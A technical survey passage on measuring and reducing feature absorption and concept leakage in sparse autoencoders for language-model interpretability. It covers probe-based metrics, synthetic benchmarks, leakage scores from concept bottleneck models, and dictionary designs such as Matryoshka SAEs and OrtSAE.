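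Hedging can also look like absorption. If a dictionary is too small to have a feature for "starts with S", features for common S words may each take on part of that direction. The sparse probe still selects at least one of them as the main feature, and the SAEBench score counts the others as absorbing on their own words, even though no general feature existed to be absorbed. But hedging can't explain the overall trend, because it decreases as dictionaries get wider, while the measured scores get worse.

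Absorption can also be counted as splitting. Suppose a general feature never fires wrongly but misses every case of one child. If the child accounts for 10% of the parent's cases, adding its feature raises F1 from 0.947 to 1. This gain exceeds 0.03, so the child's feature becomes a main feature and the score no longer reflects the gap. By the same calculation, this happens whenever a child accounts for more than about 6% of the cases. The rule suits spelling, where a single word is a tiny share of all words with a given letter. It would work poorly for the film reviews. French reviews might make up a large share of the favourable ones, and a "French" feature that absorbed "favourable" would then count as a harmless split.

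Both metrics depend on the probe. They leave out tokens that the probe misclassifies, so a weak probe limits the test to easier cases. They also treat the probe's direction as the concept's direction, but that direction can reflect correlated factors. If the S probe partly tracked word length, a feature for short words could appear to have absorbed the letter. The original metric reduces this risk by zeroing features, because a feature must also affect the model's answer to count as absorbing.

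Neither metric penalises a main feature for firing on the wrong words. A feature that fired on every token would have no misses for other features to compensate for. An absorption score therefore needs an accompanying measure of false positives.

### Beyond spelling

Karvonen and colleagues explain absorption with examples such as pigs and mammals, or India and Asia, but their scores come only from first letters. Spelling may be unrepresentative, since its child features mostly correspond to single words. Both metrics also weight every vocabulary token equally, however rare it is in real text. Absorbing a common word reduces the sparsity penalty more than absorbing a rare one, so the scores could understate how often absorption occurs in running text.

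Extending the metrics to other concepts requires labels, a good probe and, for the original version, a prompt that makes the model state the concept in one token. SAEBench avoids the need for this prompt by using projections. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* argues that labels and feature activations are enough, without a probe. Dropping the probe would make any labelled concept easy to test, but it would also remove the evidence that the model represents the concept on inputs that the feature misses. For "living room" in French, it is unclear whether the model does. The paper's tests of this approach also use first letters. HiPACE goes beyond spelling by using word families from WordNet, but it tests for the reverse effect, in which children collapse into their parent.

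Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might also be detectable without labels, from the mismatch it creates between a feature's encoder row and its decoder direction. They caution that such mismatches can have other causes.

### Synthetic benchmarks

With artificial data, researchers know every factor and can check a feature without a probe. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 factors in 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. A child can occur only with its parent, and two children of the same parent never occur together.

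The benchmark has no absorption score, but absorption should lower two of its measures, F1 and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC pairs each feature with a different factor and averages the cosine similarities between their directions. In the earlier example, where the parent occurred on 40% of inputs and the child on 10%, full absorption lowers the parent feature's F1 from 1 to 0.86. It also lowers the cosine similarity between the child's feature and its own factor to 0.71.

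Hedging also lowers both measures. Some hedging is almost inevitable because the SAEs have far fewer features than there are factors, so a poor result could come from either problem. One could use the data to test for absorption directly by comparing how often a parent's feature fires when the parent occurs alone and when each child is present.

On the benchmark, as in the first-letter task, allowing more active features made the SAEs miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often. Because the benchmark's factors are linear by construction, this pattern does not depend on how language models represent spelling.

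Rankings of SAE designs on this benchmark are less settled. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC, and the ranking held when they made the trees deeper. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about how well SAEs recover the factors' directions, which it measured by the average cosine similarity between each factor and its closest match, where 1 is perfect.

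| Design | 20 active features | 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of active features from 15 to 45, around the true average of 34. They also changed an auxiliary loss to reduce the number of Matryoshka features that almost never fired. A ranking may therefore reflect how well each design suits particular training settings, and the same may be true of rankings on language models.

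### Stability across training seeds

Chanin's audit of SAEBench found the score for spurious correlation removal unreliable. The audit gives no margin of error for the absorption score, which it left out because that score diagnoses one specific failure instead of overall quality.

Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than the noise on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. When he ranked the variants by how well a single feature could classify a concept, a different variant came first with each seed. The absorption metrics use a similar test to choose the main features, so a different seed could change which features count as main.

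The scores from Ghosh and colleagues give a rough idea of the variation between runs. With the lower L1 weight, absorption fell steadily to 0.021 at 50 million tokens but was 0.053 at 500 million. The amount of data also changed, so the difference cannot be attributed to chance alone. Still, a gap of about 0.03 between two designs, each trained once, would be weak evidence that one absorbs less.

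Scores on synthetic data vary less between seeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with five seeds per setting, and for most designs the spread in F1 and MCC was too small to see on their plots.

The absorbed words could differ each time even if the average were stable. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their seed shared about 30% of their features. A list of the words that one SAE's "starts with S" feature misses may therefore be of little use for another SAE, even one trained on the same data.

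## Measuring leakage between slots and free features

One could apply the SAEBench absorption score to a concept slot by treating the slot as the main feature. A high score would indicate bypass, meaning that free features supply much of the concept's direction. But the score does not measure what the slot carries besides its concept, so it cannot detect contamination. It also does not show whether editing the slot changes the model's behaviour as intended.

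Suppose that half of the film reviews in the earlier example are favourable. Half of the favourable reviews and a tenth of the others are in French, and the rest are in English. The dictionary has a slot for "favourable" and thousands of free features.

### Reading the concept from the free features

One can test for bypass by training a probe for the concept on the free features alone and comparing it with a probe on the slot. The probe on the free features can score above chance even without bypass. For example, if a free feature responds only to French, the probe can use it to label French reviews "favourable" and English ones "unfavourable", which is correct 70% of the time. The probe should therefore be tested separately within each language, where a French feature doesn't help and the AUC should be 0.5 if there is no bypass.

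A probe can also infer the concept from free features that mean something else, such as features for the words "masterpiece" and "boring". This is bypass if the decoder direction of the "masterpiece" feature, for example, includes the "favourable" direction, because the feature has then absorbed part of the concept. Otherwise the feature is only a clue that the review is favourable.

How much the slot and the free features each add along the concept's direction is a better measure of how the concept is divided between them than a comparison of the two probes, which does not show the division. In the earlier example of bypass, the slot supplied a tenth of the concept's direction and free features supplied the rest, yet a probe would succeed on either part because it can rescale its inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B,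 a model that makes a similar division available without a probe because each of its output scores is exactly the sum of contributions from labelled features, unlabelled features and a remainder.

### Reading a nuisance factor from the slot

The corresponding test for contamination is to predict the nuisance factor from the slot while holding the concept fixed. If the concept varied, even a perfect "favourable" slot would help to predict French.

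*Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (2026) applies this test to bird photographs, where the type of bird is the concept and the background is the nuisance factor. A separate probe for each of the two bird types predicts the background, and the leakage score is

$$D = \frac{100}{2}\sum_{l \in \{0,1\}} \left|\mathrm{AUC}_l - \tfrac12\right|,$$

which runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 50. The paper also reports a version with a small neural network as the probe. This matters for a slot, because a linear probe on a single number can only rank inputs by that number. If favourable French reviews had either very high or very low slot values and English ones fell in between, the AUC could be 0.5 despite the contamination.

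A yes-or-no label may not hold the concept fixed well enough. If French reviewers tend to be more enthusiastic, an accurate slot will have higher values on their favourable reviews. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance factor, such as a review and its translation, avoid this problem.

To detect a contaminated decoder direction, such as the one containing 0.4 of the French direction in the hedging example, one has to compare it with a probe for French, or edit the slot and see what changes. No probe on the slot's value can detect the contamination.

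### Covariance and independence

Other measures express the dependence between slots and free features as a single number, without a probe. The simplest uses the cross-covariance matrix

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[(z_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{concept}})(z_{\text{free}} - \mu_{\text{free}})^\top\big],$$

where each μ is a mean. The matrix has one entry for each pair of a slot and a free feature, and the sum of its squared entries, $\|C\|_F^2$, is zero when no pair is correlated.

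The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) generalises this. For every pair of inputs, it compares how similar their slot values are with how similar their free features are, as measured by a function called a kernel. *FairSplit* (2026) explains that HSIC with a linear kernel (a dot product) equals $\|C\|_F^2$. With a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between inputs, HSIC is zero only if the slots and free features are independent.

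Two variables can be dependent even if their covariance is zero. Suppose that a slot takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, for unfavourable, neutral and favourable reviews, and that a free feature for strong opinions is 0 when the slot is 1 and 1 otherwise. The free feature fires equally often on slot values 0 and 2, so the covariance is zero, and so is linear HSIC. Yet whenever the free feature is off, the slot must be 1. Mutual information, written *I*, is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The free feature provides 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to determine the slot. HSIC with Gaussian kernels of width 1 also detects the dependence, with a value of 0.26 on a normalised scale from 0 to 1.

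Madsen and colleagues use a linear version for Steerling-8B because the model's output is a linear function of its labelled and unlabelled parts. They argue that attributing an output to one part or the other requires only linear independence. Linear independence keeps the two contributions uncorrelated, but the unlabelled part could still encode the concept nonlinearly.

The width of a Gaussian kernel is often set to the median distance between the values being compared. For a feature that fires on fewer than about 29% of inputs, this median is zero, because the feature is zero on both inputs in most pairs. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), which measures dependence between sparse features, sets the width to the standard deviation of the positive activations instead.

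Testing one pair of features at a time can also miss leakage. Suppose that 10,000 free features are mutually uncorrelated and that each has a correlation of 0.01 with the slot. The share of the slot's variance that they explain together is the sum of the squared correlations:

$$R^2 = 10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1.$$

Suppose 10,000 uncorrelated free features each have a correlation of 0.01 with a slot. Together they predict the slot perfectly, but no single feature looks suspicious, because chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.01 in a sample of 10,000 inputs. The squared correlations sum to 1, which reveals the leakage, whereas their average is only 0.0001. A linear probe on all the free features would also detect the leakage if it were trained on well over 10,000 examples.

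Independence is also the wrong target when the concept and the nuisance factor are correlated in the data. Suppose a concept is present on half of the inputs, and a nuisance factor has a strength of 0 or 1 when the concept is absent and 0.5 or 1.5 when it is present, each equally often. In the correct dictionary, the free feature for the nuisance factor has a covariance of 0.125 with the slot. Now suppose the slot also writes half a unit of the nuisance direction, and the free feature's activation is 0.5 lower whenever the concept is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the free feature is now 0 or 1 equally often whether or not the concept is present. Every measure of dependence would give this contaminated dictionary a perfect score and the correct one a worse score. On test data where the nuisance factor is independent of the concept, the correct dictionary would score better.

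### The mutual information gap and concentration

The mutual information gap measures whether one feature holds more information about a concept than any other. For concept *k*, it is

$$\mathrm{MIG}_k = \frac{I(z_{(1)};k) - I(z_{(2)};k)}{H(k)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the features with the most and second-most information about the concept, and $H(k)$ is the concept's entropy, the number of bits needed to determine it. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a similar comparison of the best and second-best match as a measure of purity.

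For their six slots, Yang and colleagues report an average gap of 0.173, compared with 0.000 for an ordinary SAE. In a harder task with 20 relations, the gaps are 0.035 and 0.004. The slots are clearly more specific than ordinary features, but the gap does not show how specific. A gap of 0.17 could mean that the best slot has 90% of the information and another has 73%, or that they have 20% and 3%. If every question concerns exactly one of six equally common kinds of fact, perfect slots would have a gap of about 0.93. Yang and colleagues also chose both features from among the slots, so a copy of the concept in the free features would not lower the gap.

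A gap of zero is ambiguous too. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) points out that the gap approaches zero both when features lose all information and when two features are equally informative. Reporting the two amounts of information separately is more useful.

*CLEAR* (2025) defines a version for two groups of features, which subtracts the average information per feature in one group from the average in the other. With one slot and 10,000 free features, this version would miss even a perfect copy of the concept, because a copy in a single free feature would lower the score only from 1 to 0.9999.

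Concentration measures calculate what share of the total belongs to the top feature, for example

$$\frac{I(z_{(1)};k)}{\sum_j I(z_j;k)}.$$

If one free feature duplicates a perfect slot and no other feature has any information, this share falls from 1 to 0.5, so the copy can be detected. But the share counts overlapping information more than once and misses information that exists only in combinations of features. For example, suppose a concept is present in half of the inputs. One free feature fires at random on half of the inputs, and another fires when either the concept or the random feature is present, but not both. Neither free feature alone has any information about the concept, but together they determine it.

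Some general scores for SAE features can be higher for contaminated features. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) scores a feature by how many other active features its inputs share. Filus and Pokuciński expect a "bird wings" feature to score well partly because beaks and feathers occur in the same images. By the same reasoning, a "favourable" slot that fired mostly on French reviews could score better than an accurate one.

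### Leakage scores from concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied leakage longest in concept bottleneck models, where a predicted concept can contain more information about the final label than the true concept does. For example, a model that classifies birds can encode clues about the species in small variations of its "black wings" score.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this as concepts-task leakage (CTL). For a true concept $c$, its predicted value $\hat c$ and the label $y$, the score is

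$$\mathrm{CTL} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than the true concepts do. Unlike a plain covariance, both scores subtract the dependence already present in the data.

To apply CTL to a slot, one can use the nuisance factor *n* in place of the label. A positive score is then strong evidence of contamination, but a score of zero does not rule it out, because

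$$I(\hat c; n) - I(c; n) \;\le\; I(\hat c; n \mid c).$$

The right-hand side is the slot's information about the nuisance factor with the concept held fixed. A slot that detects its concept poorly loses some of the true concept's information about the nuisance factor, and this loss can hide a leak. Estimation adds further error. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) tested a measure of this kind on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it, with XGBoost the most reliable.

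Parisini and colleagues compared their scores with the accuracy a model loses when the true concepts replace all its predicted ones. A model that depends on leaked information should lose accuracy. In one experiment, two models predicted every concept and label correctly. With the true concepts inserted, one lost nothing, while the other fell 67 percentage points below the accuracy possible from those concepts. Across eight datasets, CTL correlated with this loss at 0.49 to 0.84. An older score, which trains small networks to predict each concept from the others, did worse on most datasets and indicated leakage even in models that could not leak by design.

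CTL does not detect bypass, in which a model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.05 to 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth, which gets the best score because it bypasses its concepts.

Two other tests use accuracy instead of mutual information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains linear classifiers to predict the task label from either the predicted or the true concepts. If the predicted concepts give higher accuracy, they contain information about the task label that the true concepts lack. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the concept labels no longer describe them. If the retrained models still predict the task label better than chance, information can pass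 through the concept layer regardless of what the concepts mean. Shuffling tests the design more than any particular trained model. For this test to work on a dictionary with free features, the final prediction would have to use the slots alone, since the free features could identify the task label whatever the slots contained.

### Swapping concepts and free features between inputs

Some bottleneck models have an unlabelled part, called a residual or side channel, that also contributes to the prediction. This channel is the closest equivalent to free features. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, counts it as a source of leakage.

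Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested these models in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* by inserting either the true concepts, concepts predicted for another random image, or a random residual. The table shows the accuracy in per cent for 200 bird species, on a version of the data in which the concepts are enough to identify the species.

| Model | No edit | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
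|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| Residual, no attempt at separation | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| Residual, whitened during training | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| Residual, penalty on mutual information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |

Inserting the true concepts improved every model, including the one without separation. That model lost only four points when given another image's concepts, which means that it identified most birds from the residual. The whitened model and the one with the penalty did equally well with true concepts but very differently with wrong ones, so inserting true concepts is not enough to show how much a model relies on them.

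The researchers also compared how well estimated mutual information and cross-correlation predicted accuracy after inserting true concepts. In a dataset of 100 image classes, with residuals of 4 to 32 dimensions, mutual information explained 56% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and cross-correlation explained at most 13%. But on the bird data, cross-correlation was the better predictor at five of seven residual sizes. Since neither measure was consistently better, neither can replace inserting the true concepts and measuring accuracy directly.

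In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose scoring a model by the share of its predictions that stay the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input. They found that models trained only for accuracy relied on the side channel even when the concepts were sufficient. However, a low score can also have a legitimate cause. If the label depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present, a linear final layer cannot compute it from the separate concepts, so the side channel has to supply the combination. An SAE's decoder is also linear, so some free features may legitimately represent combinations of slots.

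Replacing an SAE's free features will change much of the model's output even in a clean dictionary, so a test for leakage should measure whether behaviour that depends on the concept changes.

### Removing the concept

One can set a slot to zero and check what remains of the concept. Filus and Pokuciński do something similar for ordinary SAE features, removing those with the largest weights in a linear classifier and measuring how far its accuracy falls. This drop measures how much that classifier relied on the removed features. To find out whether other features contain the same concept, one has to train a new classifier after the removal.

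An edit's effect on other concepts also matters. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) score an edit by the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average accuracy lost on other concepts. When they set features to zero, SAE features scored better than the model's own neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they weakened each activation according to how typical it was of the target concept, SAE features scored better in 38 of 40. This suggests that many features carry several concepts at different strengths. The two losses are worth reporting separately, because a loss of 60 points on the target and 30 elsewhere gives the same score as 30 and 0.

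If the model still uses the concept after the slot is set to zero, the concept may be in the free features, but it may also be in the SAE's reconstruction error, in other layers or at other tokens.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

An edit may also fail because no edit at that place in the model could succeed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, therefore compare SAEs with a dictionary built from labels. They used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attributes matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which comes first. For each value of an attribute, the supervised feature is the average activation on sentences with that value, minus the overall average:

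$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Changing Mary to Anna means subtracting one feature and adding the other. An edit counts as accurate if the model predicts the same next word as when it receives the activation from a real sentence with Anna in it. SAE edits could also remove one feature and add another. The evaluation also measured how much of the reconstruction the removed feature had supplied, because otherwise an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order would pass perfectly, even though each edit would replace the names and their order all at once.

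SAEs trained on the test sentences with an L1 penalty did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the same sentences came close to matching it, especially when the researchers chose the best features for each edit without requiring them to have a clear meaning. L1 SAEs trained on ordinary web text did even worse than the L1 SAEs trained on the test sentences.

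Makelov and colleagues also removed the SAE's reconstruction from the activation, leaving only the average activation and the reconstruction error, and checked whether the model could still do the task. This test suits slots well, though for a slot one would remove only that slot's contribution.

A supervised dictionary is a fair reference for measuring leakage only if its data are balanced. In the film reviews, the average favourable activation minus the average unfavourable one contains 0.4 of the French direction, as much as a hedged feature does. A slot with the same contamination would match this reference perfectly, so the comparison would not detect the leakage.

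### Tests that would rule out bypass and contamination

The strongest evidence would come from matched inputs. For each review, one would need a translation and a version with the opposite verdict but otherwise as similar as possible. A slot is neither bypassed nor contaminated by language if all of the following hold:

1. **Slot edit.** Copying only the slot's value from the version with the opposite verdict changes the model's judgement of the film as much as copying the whole activation. This has to work for both adding and removing the concept, since a second copy in the free features may matter only when the slot is off.
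2. **Free-feature swap.** Copying the free features and reconstruction error from that version, while keeping the original slot value, leaves the judgement unchanged.
3. **Side effects.** Editing the slot does not make the model more or less likely to continue in French.
4. **Translation.** The slot has the same value on a review and its translation.

The slot edit and free-feature swap test for bypass, the side effects reveal a contaminated decoder direction, and the translation reveals a contaminated encoder. Small deviations are inevitable, so one would compare them with those of a supervised dictionary built on balanced data and with the variation between training seeds. Probes and dependence measures take less work and can show where to look, including at nuisance factors for which nobody has written matched inputs. For example, a slot that passes the tests for language could still be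 contaminated by review length or film genre.

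## Dictionary designs that reduce absorption

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening reconstruction, so avoiding it takes either a constraint on the weights or a different training procedure. Tied weights, one such constraint, removed absorption in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. Most later designs leave the encoder unconstrained and change the loss, the data or the arrangement of the dictionary.

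### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Its features have a fixed order, and training covers several dictionaries at once. The smallest consists of the first few features, the next adds some more, and the largest contains all of them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of all these dictionaries:

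$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - \Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i\Big) \Big\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes, $z_i$ is the activation of feature *i*, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and *b* is the decoder bias. Training also uses a small auxiliary loss, and either BatchTopK or an L1 penalty makes the activations sparse. Each feature has one activation per input, shared by every dictionary that contains it.

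Because of this sharing, gaps in early features add substantial error. In the earlier example, the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's feature. With full absorption, that feature is off when both factors are present, so the smallest dictionary outputs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the feature fired on these inputs, the dictionary would miss only the child and the error would be 1. The child's feature cannot reduce the smallest dictionary's error because it belongs only to the larger dictionary.

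The proof that absorption pays considered dictionaries with a degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1. For these, the smallest dictionary outputs $(1-\delta)v_1$ when both factors are present, and its error is $1 + \delta^2$. If each dictionary also has an L1 penalty with weight λ, the part of the total loss that depends on δ is

$$p_{11}\,\delta^2 - 2\lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta,$$

which is smallest at δ = λ. A penalty weight of 0.01 then gives a δ of 0.01. Without the smallest dictionary, any positive weight gives full absorption.

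Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a tree of factors in 20 dimensions. In an ordinary SAE, the features for parent factors switched off when a child factor was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, they stayed on, and the decoder directions closely matched the true ones.

Another example comes from a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept the broad coverage of female words and also had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue".

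The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 features and five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048 features. The results below are for 40 active features per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The table shows a loss in reconstruction, but this had little effect on the language model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions worsened about equally with either design, at least when the SAEs were allowed more active features.

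### How the inner dictionaries bring hedging back

The smallest dictionary in the example is a single-feature SAE, the setting where hedging first appeared. Its mean squared error is 0.20 with full absorption and 0.10 with the correct feature, but only 0.07 with the hedged mixture of parent and child from the earlier calculation.

The full dictionary counteracts hedging because, when the parent occurs alone, a hedged feature adds some of the child's direction and no other feature can remove it. The amount of hedging is therefore a compromise that depends on each dictionary's weight in the loss.

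Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore proposed a balanced Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies the loss of each nested dictionary by a weight $\beta_m$. If only the largest dictionary has a nonzero weight, this is an ordinary SAE, and if all weights are 1, it is a standard Matryoshka SAE.

They tried it on a parent that occurred on 25% of inputs, with three children that each accompanied it 15% of the time, and gave the inner dictionary one feature. When the inner dictionary's loss had zero weight, the parent's encoder contained negative amounts of the children. When only that loss could shape the parent's feature, the amounts were positive. At a weight of 0.25, they were close to zero. The researchers started from the correct solution, so this shows that the solution is close to stable at that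 weight, but not that training would reach it.

No single weight can prevent both absorption and hedging for every child feature. When the three child features occurred with the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, the best weight was about 0.17, which still left slight absorption by the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 32,768 features and an average of 40 active per token. The nested dictionaries had 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features, and each had a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. Over ten seeds per setting, SAEs with a fraction of about 0.75 did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs at classifying text with a single feature and at removing one class of text without affecting others, and absorption remained low. Scores for spurious correlation removal were better at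 higher fractions. The researchers could not explain this, since those scores should measure much the same thing as the test of removing one class.

Bussmann and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they gave the smaller dictionaries less weight. The reconstructions then preserved the model's predictions as well as BatchTopK's did, but absorption increased. Using ten nested dictionaries instead of five reduced absorption slightly, but the features were harder to interpret and the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well.

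Another possible drawback is that children collapse into their parent at a lower sparsity penalty, as Zhang and colleagues expect. When the parent's feature already fires, firing a child's feature as well lowers the loss only if it removes more error than the sparsity penalty adds. But they assume that the innermost feature points along the parent's direction, which hedging makes doubtful.

### Penalties on similar decoder directions

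An absorbing feature writes some of its parent's direction, so the two decoder directions become more alike. In the fully absorbed dictionary from the proof, their cosine similarity is 0.71, compared with 0 in the correct one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise this similarity directly. At each training step they divide the features at random into *K* chunks $C_k$ and add

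$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\; j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE. Each feature therefore pays only for its nearest neighbour within its chunk. Comparing all 65,536 features would involve about 2.1 billion pairs per step, and eight chunks reduce this to an eighth. In exchange, a given parent and child share a chunk in only about one step out of eight.

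The penalty may be too weak in some important cases. For example, the feature for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe. If its similarity to the general S feature is about as low, the squared similarity is only about 0.014, and some other feature could easily be its nearest neighbour.

Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption than BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 70 active features per token. They also compared four designs at layer 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. All SAEs in the table had 65,536 features, with about 70 active per token, so the comparison is fair within each model. "SCR" is the score for spurious correlation removal, where higher is better.

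| Design | Gemma variance explained | Gemma absorption | Gemma SCR | Llama variance explained | Llama absorption | Llama SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.144 | 0.704 | 0.490 | 0.060 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.769 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.385 | 0.722 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.322 | 0.762 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE removed about half of the absorption and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance. The Matryoshka SAE removed most of the absorption but lost three to five points. In these experiments, a Matryoshka SAE took 15% longer to train than BatchTopK, and OrtSAE took 4% to 11% longer when the researchers computed its penalty on every fifth step.

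Decoder directions can have low similarity even when the features are wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used high similarity as a sign that the sparsity budget, the number of features allowed to fire at once, is too low. A penalty that directly lowers similarity could hide this sign without correcting the budget. It would also push apart the decoder directions of two features whose factors have overlapping directions in the network.

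*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared overlap between every pair of decoder directions, not only between nearest neighbours. The penalty is meant to let someone edit one feature with little effect on the others. Some overlap must remain when there are more features than dimensions.

#### A penalty across inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, keep the comparison of decoder directions but use it only to select pairs of features. For each feature and its nearest neighbour, they penalise the root of the summed squared activations over a whole batch:

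$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_x z_1(x)^2} + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_x z_2(x)^2}.$$

Weighting the penalty based on the squared cosine similarity of the two directions keeps it from merging unrelated features. To show how the penalty differs from L1, the example uses a batch of 100 inputs, 30 with the parent alone and 10 with both factors, and decoder directions of length one.

| Degree of absorption δ | L1 penalty | Penalty across the batch |
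|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 9.49 |
| 0.37 | 47.0 | 9.20 |
| 1 | 44.1 | 9.95 |

L1 is lowest with full absorption, whereas the new penalty is highest there. But its minimum is at a δ of 0.37, so on its own it favours partial absorption over none. In general, the minimum is at

$$\delta = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{R}},$$

where *R* is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, divided by the sum of the child's squared strengths. Here *R* is 3. In SAEs with 65,536 features, Jin and colleagues measured a median *R* of about 82, which gives a δ of 0.10. They calculate that the penalty would push absorption down in 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs, and describe the rest as marginal cases in which neither feature carries a strong signal. They report less splitting and less absorption with no loss in reconstruction.

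### Explicitly hierarchical dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs order features by level but do not specify which child feature belongs to which parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds these parent-child links into the dictionary by giving each top-level feature its own small SAE for more specific features. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss includes a term for reconstruction by the top level alone, but its weight is only 0.1 because the top level has less capacity.

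Another term pushes each top-level encoder row to be perpendicular to the decoder columns of the other top-level features. This would discourage hedging between these features, but it does not prevent absorption. In the proof's dictionaries, the parent's encoder row is $v_1 - \delta v_2$ and the child's decoder column is $v_2 + \delta v_1$. Their dot product is δ − δ = 0, so the term is zero for any degree of absorption. Any protection against absorption has to come from the top level's reconstruction and from the hierarchy itself.

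One might look for parents and children in an existing dictionary by finding pairs in which the child's feature fires only when the parent's does. Cao and Thai (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this rule often pairs unrelated features. A feature that fires on most tokens, such as one for position in the text, could be mistaken for the parent of almost any other feature. The rule would also miss the pair "starts with S" and "short" in an SAE with absorption, because the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on the tokens where the "short" feature does. Tree SAE adds a condition on reconstruction and learns the pairs during training. Cao and Thai report that it finds hierarchical pairs much better than existing SAEs and performs about as well as they do on several standard benchmarks.

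*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead. Its SAE picks one feature, subtracts that feature's contribution from the activation, and picks the next to fit what remains. Successive features then tend to be perpendicular, as a parent and its child should be, while siblings may still overlap. This does not rule out absorption either. If the dictionary already has a feature along $v_1 + v_2$, that feature is the best fit for an input with both factors, so the encoder picks it first and nothing remains for the parent's feature to explain.

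### Masking tokens and masking features

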